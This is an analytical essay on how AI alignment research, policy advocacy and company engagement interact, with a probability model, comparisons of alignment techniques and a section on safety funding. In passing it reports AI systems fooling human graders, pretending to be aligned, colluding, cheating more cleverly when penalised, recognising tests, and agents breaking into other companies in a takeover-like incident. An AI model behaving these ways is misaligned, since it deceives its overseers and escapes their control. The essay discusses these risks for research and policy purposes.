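A reader objected that the plan assumes what it is meant to achieve, since the first system must already be trustworthy. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated hand learned to look as if it were holding a ball, because the people grading it couldn't tell that it wasn't. The reader imagined an AI system similarly producing arguments for an alignment plan that only looked sound. joshc had acknowledged part of this objection, writing that systems able to do hard research might already be scheming,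 but he thinks starting such a chain is notably easier than aligning a superintelligence directly.

The speed of progress matters a great deal. A commenter on *The problem*, a statement of MIRI's position, thought its argument relied on very rapid progress, and that three years of work with nearly human-level systems would make a takeover much harder to predict. Capabilities have advanced gradually enough so far for companies to correct many faults between models. But the steps aren't always small enough. Within weeks of describing Astra as better aligned, OpenAI halted the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over unauthorised behaviour.

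Experiments on weak systems can still be informative, even though MIRI is right that none can prove that a method will work on a superintelligence. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned. One reader of the essay argued that today's systems provide evidence about the hard parts, because they often resemble people more than the ruthless optimisers that pessimists had expected. This should make us less worried, but probably only a little, since a model that can't take over has little opportunity to reveal whether it would.

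### Techniques that fail together

Companies often reply that no single method has to be perfect, because several imperfect ones can back each other up. How much this helps depends on whether the methods fail independently. If ten safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing and they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion, but if they all fail under the same conditions, the chance is still 10%.

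Combining safeguards helps much less when the same condition can defeat all of them. Suppose three safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. But if half of each safeguard's risk comes from one condition that defeats all three, that chance rises to just over 5%, about 50 times as high.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how much overlap there is between seven techniques. They considered seven conditions that might make a technique fail:

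- Developers refuse to bear the cost of safety.
- AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in general.
- Judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it.
- Models learn the wrong lesson from alignment training and behave badly in new situations.

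| Technique | How it works | Conditions it should withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate outputs, and training favours the ones they prefer | Cost, collusion |
| AI feedback | An AI rates outputs against written principles | Cost |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | Cost |
| Debate | Two AIs argue in front of a human judge | Early pretence; cost unclear |
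| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | Cost, capability jumps, collusion, narrow bad habits, hard-to-judge work |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | Early pretence, narrow bad habits, hard-to-judge work, wrong lessons; capability jumps and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger one on the combined results | Capability jumps, early pretence, collusion, narrow bad habits, hard-to-judge work |

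Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest techniques to add to existing models, but they fail under almost all the same conditions. A company could use all three and have them all fail because one model learned early in training to pretend to be aligned. Every technique except Scientist AI is vulnerable to models learning something other than what their training was meant to teach.

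The ratings come from theoretical argument, not experiments, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. In their table, they rate iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. Their main recommendation doesn't depend on every rating being right, though. A company can gain more protection from a fairly unreliable technique that fails under different conditions from its existing ones than from a more reliable technique that duplicates them.

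One proposal is to combine debate with representation engineering, because each is meant to cover most of the other's weaknesses, but nobody knows whether the two work together in practice. Scientist AI, the approach behind Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, also has support. Its main weakness is that such systems would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

### How human feedback became standard practice

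Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best example of developers adopting a safety technique. People compare a model's outputs, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the original model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. RLHF lets people teach a model qualities they can recognise but can't easily write down as rules, such as politeness.

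In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains why he worked on RLHF between 2017 and 2020 and why he still stands behind that work. He wanted to solve alignment problems and expected simple versions of RLHF to run into trouble because people struggle to judge the consequences of an AI's actions. RLHF has since become a routine part of building language models, including models that companies train with little concern about catastrophe.

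Developers do adopt safety methods, but they had a commercial reason to adopt RLHF. It turned erratic text generators into assistants that followed instructions and were less likely to insult customers, at a moderate cost. Its success is little evidence about whether a company would adopt a method that made its best model slower or less capable. As far as Dung and Mai know, no leading system had used debate or iterated amplification by 2025, and iterated amplification would require a person to break down every task.

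OpenAI has since accepted some costs of this kind. It monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers let the model use tools, which OpenAI says takes significant computing power. But it did so after its agents had broken into other companies, and it still gave Astra a design that safety experts feared would set a bad precedent. The third premise looks true of methods that help sell products or prevent embarrassing incidents. There is much less evidence that it is true of expensive precautions against dangers nobody has yet seen.

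### Safety research that speeds up AI

The features that made RLHF easy to adopt also made AI more useful. When work meant to improve safety unintentionally speeds up AI capabilities, the effect is called a capability externality. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that RLHF had a huge one. In the commenter's view, ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 in little besides RLHF, and it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. The commenter compared the effect to around $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities.

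The estimate is a guess, and it depends on what would have happened without the safety researchers. The commenter was disputing an earlier claim that imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, works nearly as well. Another comment pointed out that John Schulman, who led the team behind ChatGPT, already specialised in reinforcement learning and would obviously have tried the safety researchers' method or something equally good. If so, safety researchers sped up the race by much less than $10 billion's worth.

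But that defence also reduces the credit safety researchers deserve for making models safer. If Schulman's team would have developed RLHF a year later anyway, safety researchers are responsible for only one year of its benefits and harms. The net effect depends on what people did with that year. Researchers had more time to discover the method's flaws, but companies also had a better product to sell in the meantime.

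It is hard to measure safety separately from capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues found that models with greater general ability did better on many safety tests. A company could therefore report progress in safety just by training a larger model. Chen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by starting with a fixed model and measuring what their agents' training changed.

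How much alignment research speeds up capabilities also depends on the kind of research. A method for detecting hidden deception might help a company sell its models to nervous customers, but it wouldn't directly make the models better at programming. The effect of automating alignment research is less clear, because an agent that can propose training methods, run experiments and learn from the results can do the same for capabilities, where success is usually easier to measure. If alignment and capabilities research both became ten times as fast, the time left to solve alignment might not grow.

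### Aligned systems can follow bad orders

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier. This is partly because an aligned system is usually defined as one that tries to do what its designers or users want, whatever that is. A perfectly obedient system would therefore help a would-be dictator, even though a misaligned one might refuse.

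Companies can train a model to follow its developer's rules even when a user objects. OpenAI says Astra resists attempts to trick it into breaking its rules better than Sol did, so alignment can reduce misuse by ordinary customers. Alignment doesn't protect against misuse by the developer, or by a thief who copies the model and retrains it. Leike concedes that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that is just as clever as the original.

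If the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI were 20% and the chance of catastrophic misuse were 5%, an alignment method that cut the chance of takeover to 5% but doubled the chance of misuse would still lower the total from about 25% to 15%. If it raised the chance of misuse to 25%, the total would rise to about 30%. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone who worries mainly about dictators or terrorists may value alignment research much less than someone who worries about rogue AI.

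Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung believe that alignment methods that don't increase misuse are possible in principle, and they don't conclude that researchers should leave AI misaligned. They recommend making systems harder to manipulate, monitoring them, and above all governing them well. Preventing any one person from controlling a powerful model would also help, but that depends more on laws and company rules than on how the model works.

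### How to recognise progress

The first sign of progress on the second premise would be successful predictions. Researchers would choose a method using one generation of models and correctly predict which faults the next generation would have. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to make such predictions from the faults of earlier generations. A series of correct predictions would be better evidence that a method works on superintelligence than a good score on a test that developers had been trying to pass, though it wouldn't be proof.

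Researchers could also test themselves on problems with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another tries to find them with AI help. If reviewers missed half the planted errors, nobody should trust them to approve a real safety assessment. They also propose asking AI systems to continue research projects that people have finished but the systems haven't seen.

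Tests measure common faults much better than rare ones. If a model completed 54,000 tasks without a serious failure, we could say with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 18,000 tasks. A company running a million tasks a day could still have up to 55 serious failures daily. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure, and even those would be informative only if the model behaved the same way outside the tests. Transformer quotes Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, as saying that companies need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risk people accept from other sources, such as nuclear reactors.

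A cleverer model can also make the tests less reliable. It may recognise them more easily, write down less of its reasoning, or produce research that people can't properly check. Scores could keep improving while the evidence got worse. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older essay on the plan to use weaker AI systems to align stronger ones, predicts that developers will end up unsure whether they have succeeded. They would then have to decide whether to release a system that might be catastrophic or hold it back without being able to show that it is dangerous.

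## Whether the strategies help or hinder one another

Researchers may be unable to tell a company whether its newest model is safe. A law can still specify what the company must do in that case, for example by forbidding release until tests can clearly show whether the model is safe. Such a law would also make better tests more valuable, because their results would affect whether the company could release the model. Economists call two activities complements if more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if more of one makes the other less valuable, as owning a good raincoat makes an umbrella less useful.

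Strategies that are substitutes can make each other less useful without hindering each other. One strategy hinders another only if it lowers the other's chance of success, for example if a public campaign against a company leads the company to shut out its evaluators.

### A worked model

Let *g* be the chance that governments hold back dangerous systems, *k* the chance that a workable method for making powerful AI safe exists in time, and *a* the chance that companies use such a method. All the values below are invented. Suppose that holding back would be enough by itself. The world is then safe if governments hold back, or if they don't but a method exists and companies use it:

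P(safe) = g + (1 − g)ka

The table sets *g* at 0.1 throughout and compares poor prospects for research and adoption with good ones.

| | Poor prospects: k = 0.4, a = 0.5 | Good prospects: k = 0.8, a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of safety | 0.28 | 0.748 |
| Gain from adding 0.05 to g | 0.040 | 0.014 |
| Gain from adding 0.05 to k | 0.0225 | 0.0405 |
| Gain from adding 0.05 to a | 0.018 | 0.036 |

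In this version of the model, policy is a substitute for the other two strategies, because a government halt makes a difference only when research and adoption would have failed. Policy is the best place to add effort when prospects are poor and research and adoption fail 80% of the time, but the worst when prospects are good and they fail 28% of the time. Research and engagement are complements, since a method is worth more if companies will use it. Raising *k* from 0.4 to 0.45 gains 0.0225 if half of companies' decisions go the right way and 0.0405 if 90% do.

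A second route to safety is valuable partly because plans that depend on many conditions are fragile. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that must all hold for Google's April 2025 safety plan to work. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. Adding an independent plan with a 10% chance of working would raise the chance that at least one plan works to about 49%.

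But many advocates of a halt don't think it would be enough by itself. They want it to buy time for research. Suppose a halt raises the chance of a method from 0.4 to 0.7, and the chance that companies use it from 0.5 to 0.9 because they are no longer in such a hurry:

P(safe) = g(0.7)(0.9) + (1 − g)(0.4)(0.5)

If better research raises both chances of a method by 0.05, the gain is 0.027 when *g* is 0.1 and 0.035 when *g* is 0.5. Research is worth more when a halt is more likely, so policy and research are complements here.

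The kind of research also matters. If researchers improve only the quick method that a racing company would use, the same 0.05 gains 0.0225 when *g* is 0.1 and 0.0125 when *g* is 0.5. If their work helps only after years of delay, it gains 0.0045 when *g* is 0.1 and 0.0225 when *g* is 0.5. Quick fixes substitute for a slowdown and slow, fundamental work depends on one, so a researcher who expects governments to fail should probably choose different projects from one who expects a treaty.

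Some critics doubt that a halt would help research. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general AI system to study, and they mostly did theory and toy experiments. Researchers could still study existing AI systems during a halt, though after several years they might run out of things to learn from them. In the model, a halt still helps as long as the chance of finding an alignment method during it stays above about 0.22, because companies would be much more likely to use one if there were a halt.

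The model's biggest omission is cost. Adding 0.05 to *g* might take three times as much money as adding 0.05 to *k*. If so, even with poor prospects, policy would gain only about 0.013 for the same money that would gain 0.0225 in research. The model also leaves out misuse and treats the three chances as independent, although an accident like the Hugging Face break-in can alarm governments and companies at the same time. It changes one number at a time, while real activities often raise one and lower another.

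### How much political will there is

Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote "AI 2040: Plan A" with five others, had earlier used similar labels to sort situations by how much political will exists. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes how much time each situation would allow for safety work. The last three columns of the table are inferences from his descriptions.

| Plan | Political will and time | Policy advocacy | Engagement | Alignment research |
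|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation; about 10 years | Wins the agreement and keeps it enforced | Gets companies to support and obey it | Has time for fundamental work |
| B | The US government secures a lead of 1–3 years | Persuades Washington to act | Improves security and researchers' access | Pursues what a few years allow |
| C | A leading company spends its own lead of 2–9 months | Can mostly help beforehand, through disclosure rules | Persuades executives to spend the lead on safety | Supplies methods that are ready to use |
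| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | As in Plan C | Gets good people into the team and wins it resources | Supplies methods cheap enough for a reluctant company |
| E | Almost nobody makes an effort | Tries to create political will | Tries to create it within companies | Produces results that few people would use |

In Plan C, the company would use its lead to become able to hand over safety work to AI systems, perhaps by rather improvised means. In Plan D, the small team would try to get as much research as possible out of the AIs and prepare for a handover that is at least plausibly safe.

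Greenblatt estimates that the risk of an AI takeover is 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Advocates who moved one percentage point of probability from E to A would therefore reduce the total risk by 0.68 percentage points. He still concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, because he considers how likely each situation is as well as how dangerous it is. This focus makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important.

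His estimates date from October 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke out and before AI became a campaign issue, so anyone using the scheme today would have to reassess how much political will to expect. The scheme also shows why success in one strategy changes the value of another. If research made a company's six-month lead nearly as safe as a ten-year treaty, there would be less reason to campaign for the treaty.

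People can also prepare for more than one plan. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough supplement to "AI 2040: Plan A". The supplement covers what a responsible company should do in a Plan C situation. The AI 2040 project's preferred future depends on a deal between governments, but some of its work would be useful without one.

### Cases of help

*A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* recommends four kinds of work: alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI projects, and information security. It describes each as likely to reduce the risk, but also reports that many of its readers think careful AI projects do more harm than good.

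Evaluations are the best example of the strategies building on one another. Researchers designed tests for dangerous behaviour, and companies began to run them voluntarily or let outsiders run them. The EU's AI Act now requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods. Legislators couldn't sensibly have demanded tests that nobody knew how to run, and the requirement will become more useful as researchers improve the tests.

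Without a rule requiring it to act, a company can ignore an inconvenient test result. Rodriguez (2026) says in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was already hard to monitor and that the model recognised tests about half the time. By her account, the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. She also says that since 2025 OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A law could close that loophole, but it would have to specify what happens after an inconclusive test, because the company could still release the model if the regulator had to prove it was dangerous.

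Company security could decide whether a slowdown works. Zvi writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano wants to pause improvements to frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready. Christiano fears that if a company built a very powerful system and then delayed it for safety reasons, somebody might steal the system or the techniques behind it and use the delay to catch up. By preventing such theft, a company's security engineers make a government's slowdown more likely to succeed.

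Christiano has worked on all three strategies. He helped invent RLHF at OpenAI, led safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, and now runs the Alignment Research Center while sitting on the OpenAI Foundation's board. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces lectures in which he used technical findings to argue for slowing down. Training rewards models for high scores, and when developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or try to take complete control. Alignment research can therefore be useful even when it uncovers problems without solving them, because governments can learn from it why they might need to act.

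Researchers have also asked for rules that would make their own work easier. Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism* says that Apollo Research has called for companies to report to the government how much of their AI research they have automated. Outsiders need these figures to judge how much time is left for alignment, and companies have a commercial reason to keep them secret.

AI company employees helped bring the question of pacing AI development to policymakers with their July letter. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that on the day the letter appeared, Sam Altman told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Fist and Khan, analysts at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wrote policy proposals in response to the letter. The proposals, set out with colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, include developing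 verification technology that would let parties who distrust each other make agreements. Fist and Khan aren't sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they want governments to prepare the means because the kind of slowdown they prefer would be impossible without preparation.

### Access and silence

Insiders may risk their jobs by helping outsiders. When OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October, its safety staff lost colleagues and the evaluators lost a contact. The reasons for the firings are disputed, but if two of the researchers are right that they were over contacts with outside safety organisations, one form of engagement damaged another.

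Open critics don't always lose access to AI companies, though. METR's August account of what OpenAI's agents had done was unflattering, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November. It helps if a critic has skills the company needs and reports findings it can check. Someone who denounces the company's staff as immoral has less to offer them. In Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US says nobody who works at Anthropic can be serious about safety. The interviewer, who belongs to PauseAI US, asks whether she risks alienating allies for little benefit.

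Keeping quiet about AI companies' conduct can also hinder policy advocacy. *What just happened?* argues that people in alignment long accepted arguments for building AI carefully but almost never called out companies that misused those arguments. If that is right, good relations with companies delayed the public criticism that policy advocates needed and gave other activists a reason to distrust AI safety advocates. Jasmine Sun, a writer interviewed in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, says many people on the left regarded AI safety advocates as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the companies.

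The companies' money has a similar effect. In July, Leicht expected many AI company employees to become rich when their employers went public and to spend some of their money on safety policy. This could help advocates reach politicians in both parties. But he warned that spending too visibly through a few organisations would provoke a backlash, and he thought earlier industry spending had already made some candidates avoid discussing AI. An employee who defends a capabilities job by promising to donate the salary should take this risk into account.

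### When good news weakens the case for rules

Progress in alignment can reduce the pressure for regulation. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* ("taxes" are the extra burdens of making AI safe) acknowledges that good plans might give people an excuse to demand that AI development go at full speed, which would be disastrous if the plans failed. The essay still recommends being open about the plans.

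In the worked model, less regulation would be a reasonable response to real progress, since a halt is worth less when a method is likely to exist and companies are likely to use it. The danger is that legislators will overestimate progress. If researchers have a 40% chance of success but legislators read a reassuring paper and believe the chance is 80%, they will think a halt is worth much less than it is.

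In Shapira's *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, Stephen Casper, a computer scientist joining Harvard's public policy school, supports a pause and says he would also like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He worries less about rogue AI than about a few companies using obedient AI to dominate everyone else. If he is right about the main danger, making AI more controllable could increase the risk. Shapira, who worries more about rogue AI, replied that advocates of a pause already had enough to argue for without attacking alignment teams.

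Casper's position makes more sense as an objection to one kind of alignment than to safety research in general. Research that makes an AI system obey a company's chief executive more reliably would not help prevent the domination he fears, but a test that exposes the system's hidden loyalty to that executive would.

### What radicals do to moderates

A movement's most radical members can affect how people see its moderates, which sociologists call a radical flank effect. A demand to ban superintelligence may make compulsory audits look reasonable by comparison, or it may convince legislators that audits are the first step towards a ban. Congress has received both kinds of proposal, but that doesn't show whether the Sanders bill has made the FRONTIER Act easier or harder to pass.

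Radical demands and radical methods can have different effects. MIRI makes a radical demand peacefully, while the person who attacked Altman's home in April 2026 used violence. Omar Wasow's study of 1960s protests gives reason to avoid violent methods, but it provides little evidence about whether a peaceful campaign should ask for more or less.

The April attack shows how easily critics can connect the two. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord, an online chat forum, over about two years. Elmore had spoken at a protest the month before the attack. A few dozen posts on an open forum don't make an organisation responsible for a crime it condemned, but opponents can imply that it was by presenting these facts together.

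Many specialists had feared even a peaceful mass movement, and Sun says they hesitated to talk to Bernie Sanders or Tucker Carlson in case it proved destructive. After the Hugging Face break-in, the specialists' warnings and the wider public's anger about AI combined anyway. The specialists gained allies they had failed to win through years of talk about extinction, but no control over what those allies would ask for. Fist and Khan worry that a backlash will lead to badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on data centres, and voters have since passed dozens of local restrictions.

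### The dispute over stopping unilaterally

The same disagreement arose among AI safety advocates in autumn 2026, when Scott Alexander published the essay "Against SURA", his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As he defines it, SURA holds that companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if their rivals won't. Employees who take it seriously should quit, even those who work on alignment or at the most careful company. A country that takes it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries race on. He complains that its supporters have no plan for what happens if the race then continues without them.

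Alexander uses "Plan A" for any attempt at a global pause and "Plan C" for everything else, so his labels don't match Greenblatt's. The names "mutual pause" and "careful lead" are clearer. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises the careful lead as a sequence of steps. First, companies that care about alignment get as far ahead as they can. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They then release it as late as they can before less careful companies catch up.

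Zvi Mowshowitz summarised Alexander's essay as nine claims and answered each of them.

| Alexander's claim | Zvi's reply |
|---|---|
| Many actions that help win a mutual pause make survival less likely if the pause fails | True in general, but often false of the actions in question |
| A careful lead needs companies that care about alignment, while a pause needs public awareness, informed politicians and verification technology | All of these help both plans, to different degrees |
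| SURA damages the careful lead | True if everyone followed it, but unclear for one more person |
| A mutual pause is best but probably won't happen, so much of the hope lies in a careful lead | True, and Alexander's strongest point |
| People should support a pause while preparing for a careful lead | True of the world as a whole, but not obviously of each person or group |
| SURA sacrifices the careful lead to maximise the chance of a pause | Extreme forms might, but reasonable ones probably help even the careful lead |
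| SURA makes sense only if some of these are true: alignment is nearly hopeless, racing is wrong in itself, racing wastes valuable time, or resignations help | These are key arguments for SURA, but it could be right even if all four were false |
| SURA lowers even the chance of a pause | Probably false for one more person |
| AI safety circles have reached a consensus in favour of SURA | False, and few people hold the full version |

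Several of these replies depend on whether everyone acts or just one more person does. If every careful employee quit, a company might go ahead with nobody left to object, but if one of a hundred quits and explains why, the company loses little safety expertise and the public learns that employee's reasons. Alexander's view of the movement as a whole and Zvi's view of the next resignation can therefore both be right.

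They disagree more deeply about how well a careful lead would work. In an exchange Zvi quotes, Alexander estimates a 25% chance of catastrophe overall and at least a 90% chance that a really good version of the careful lead would succeed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect a lead of six to twelve months to solve alignment. Zvi is unsure. He thinks the technical approach may not work, companies may carry it out badly, and even aligned AIs could lead to disaster if nobody has a good plan for what to do with them.

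In the worked model, whether a campaign for unilateral stopping reduces risk depends on the prospects for research and adoption. Suppose the campaign raises the chance of a government halt by 0.05 but lowers the chance of adoption by 0.05 by driving careful people out of companies. With good prospects, the model gives a 25% chance of catastrophe without the campaign, the same as Alexander's estimate. The campaign then lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 0.748 to 0.728. With poor prospects, it raises that chance from 0.28 to 0.303. Alexander and his critics could therefore agree about the campaign's effects on a halt and on adoption but disagree about whether to support it, if they judge those prospects differently.

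Alexander also thinks SURA could make a mutual pause less likely. In his satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (Astral Codex Ten, March), a supporter keeps proposing a verifiable agreement with China, and an opponent keeps answering that a unilateral pause would be surrender. Advocates who do want America to stop alone would make that misunderstanding harder to correct. But resignations have attracted attention that policy papers rarely get. Sun's account of the autumn credits Jacob Coxon's post, the pacing letter, the break-in and existing anger about data centres, so it is unclear how much the resignation added by itself.

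Vitalik objects on moral grounds to the idea that a careful company should race to get ahead. He cites a principle from Alexander's own older essays, that people should use methods that would make the world better if everyone used them. Racing ahead because you trust yourself fails this test, since a company with worse values can reason the same way. The strategy also has a practical problem, because if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each believe they are the careful one, all three will speed up, which may leave none of them with a lead to use for safety work.

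Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's example encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt better practices. He points out that Anthropic could set a good example from second place. This would weaken the case for having a careful company in the lead, though a company in second place would have no lead time to use for alignment work when it mattered.

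*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) includes Alexander's answer to Vitalik. Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. If both fail, he doesn't think the better side should surrender. Similarly, he opposes war but wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would also like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but wouldn't want one to disarm while its enemies kept theirs.

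Pace replies with different comparisons. In one, Mexican drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens prepares to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. A government that stopped the cartels would presumably arrest the citizens too. Alexander's examples assume that the better side can win without causing the disaster, while Pace's assume that the better side is adding to the danger. Which set fits AI depends on how likely a careful company is to keep control of what it builds, which is part of the disagreement about alignment.

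Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea (*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, 2026). Irving proposes that one frontier company stop its capabilities research, move its staff to alignment and products instead of firing them, and resume if others don't follow. Suppose a company with a six-month lead stops for two months. If its rivals continue, it still has a four-month lead, and if they stop too, everyone gains time. This answers the charge that supporters of stopping have no plan for a race that continues.

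Irving also doubts that it is easier to get companies to promise a pause on condition that everyone else pauses, as the StopTheRace.ai protesters asked. Each company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped, and companies seldom act on such evidence. A company that pauses alone can define the pause to fit its own teams and projects. His plan only partly avoids this problem, because the company must still judge whether enough rivals have followed before it decides to resume.

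About a week before Irving wrote, Anthropic disclosed a limited version of his plan, a delay to its next model. But Anthropic's decision in January depends on its own progress, not on what its rivals do, so those rivals have less reason to stop than they would under Irving's plan.

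## How money and people are divided among the three

Philanthropic money for research can mostly be moved from one strategy to another, but people are harder to move, and officials' attention mostly cannot be moved. People who argue about which strategy deserves more resources often assume that one strategy could use whatever another gives up. Geoffrey Irving's plan depends on a company moving its capabilities researchers to alignment, which a chief executive could order within days. A Senate lobbyist could not become a machine learning researcher that quickly, and a US charity cannot legally spend its money on an election campaign.

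### What donors give

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main philanthropic funders give, with figures as of 1 November 2026. Manifund, which runs a funding platform itself, warns that many of the figures are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main uncertainty about 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Covers all catastrophic risks, not just AI |
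| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | No published list of AI safety grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Comes from a hiring page since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | An upper limit that includes other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Not known | $100M | A plan, with over $60M raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | Covers the main grant round only |
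| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Overlaps with other funders |
| Six smaller funders | About $32M | About $93M | Mostly estimates |

The columns add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Some of that money appears twice because funders give to one another, and much of the 2026 total is money that funders have only said they expect to give. By mid-October, Coefficient's public database listed $287 million in 2026 grants from the two funds that Manifund counts. Three large grants that Coefficient has announced but not entered there would bring the sum to about $527 million, a little over half of the expected $1 billion. If we use that lower figure and leave out the OpenAI Foundation, the 2026 total is still about $1.1 billion, about twice the 2025 total.

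Funding has grown unevenly. SFF, which distributes money mainly for the investor Jaan Tallinn, gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025 before nearly doubling this year. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made many small grants to individuals, fell from $5–6 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025 and then closed.

Manifund sorts this funding by funder, not by strategy, so its figures don't show how much goes to alignment research and how much to policy. Coefficient comes closest to providing a breakdown. It says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building. The difference between that and the $409 million doesn't measure policy funding, because the $351 million counts commitments and the $409 million counts published grants. Field-building also trains people who may end up working on any of the three strategies. These figures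 suggest that technical work and training receive most of the largest funder's AI money, but the share going to advocacy is unknown.

Philanthropic totals also leave out much of the money spent on politics. Public First's $63 million for the midterms is about as much as SFF expects to distribute in its whole main round.

A foundation can move money from an alignment group to a policy institute within a budget year if someone has found one worth funding. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has the equivalent of 75 people working on AI safety grants, so each would have to allocate over $13 million to give away a billion dollars. That workload favours large grants to organisations the staff already know, such as the more than $70 million that Coefficient gave Redwood Research over two years.

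Small projects face a different shortage, a lack of money. This year a new programme called grantmaking.ai offered $1 million and drew 581 applicants. Reviewers endorsed 91 of the projects, but the money covered only 33. Some of the other 58 may have found support elsewhere, but the gap suggests that AI safety has not run out of projects worth funding.

### What the companies spend

Frontier AI companies don't publish safety budgets that outsiders can compare. One company might count an engineer who patches its servers as safety staff, while another counts her as security staff. OpenAI once promised a fifth of its computing power to safety work, but nobody outside the company could convert that share into dollars.

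In its latest transfer, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work. If each costs the company $1 million a year, an assumed but plausible figure, 100 of them would cost $100 million, as much as Astralis hopes to give away in 2026. The companies' internal spending on safety could therefore easily exceed what most foundations give, even without counting the cost of chips.

Companies' contributions to outside researchers are easier to see. In October the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year at Nvidia's own valuation, though providing it may cost Nvidia less. Mercor, which sells training data to AI companies, has promised $5 million. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading companies' joint safety body, set up a fund of just over $10 million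 in 2023. It has announced no new grantees in 2026, and it appears to be winding the fund down.

AI companies' money can barely move between the three strategies. Someone campaigning to halt AI development can't apply for a share of Anthropic's alignment budget, and if Anthropic cut that budget, the savings would most likely go to products. Engagement can persuade companies to spend more on alignment, but philanthropists can't redirect that spending.

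### How many people there are

Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the size of the field, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on other AI safety work. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. He counted staff at each organisation and had to guess many of the numbers, especially for safety teams within companies. The 2025 estimates are also a year old, and funding has at least doubled since. If they are about right, Anthropic's latest transfer alone involves as many people as a sixth of the technical field in 2025.

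"Everything else" includes people who run courses, offices and grant programmes, so it is a poor guide to how many people are trying to change laws. Jason Green-Lowe, who then ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, estimated in 2025 that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. He thought advocates should outnumber researchers.

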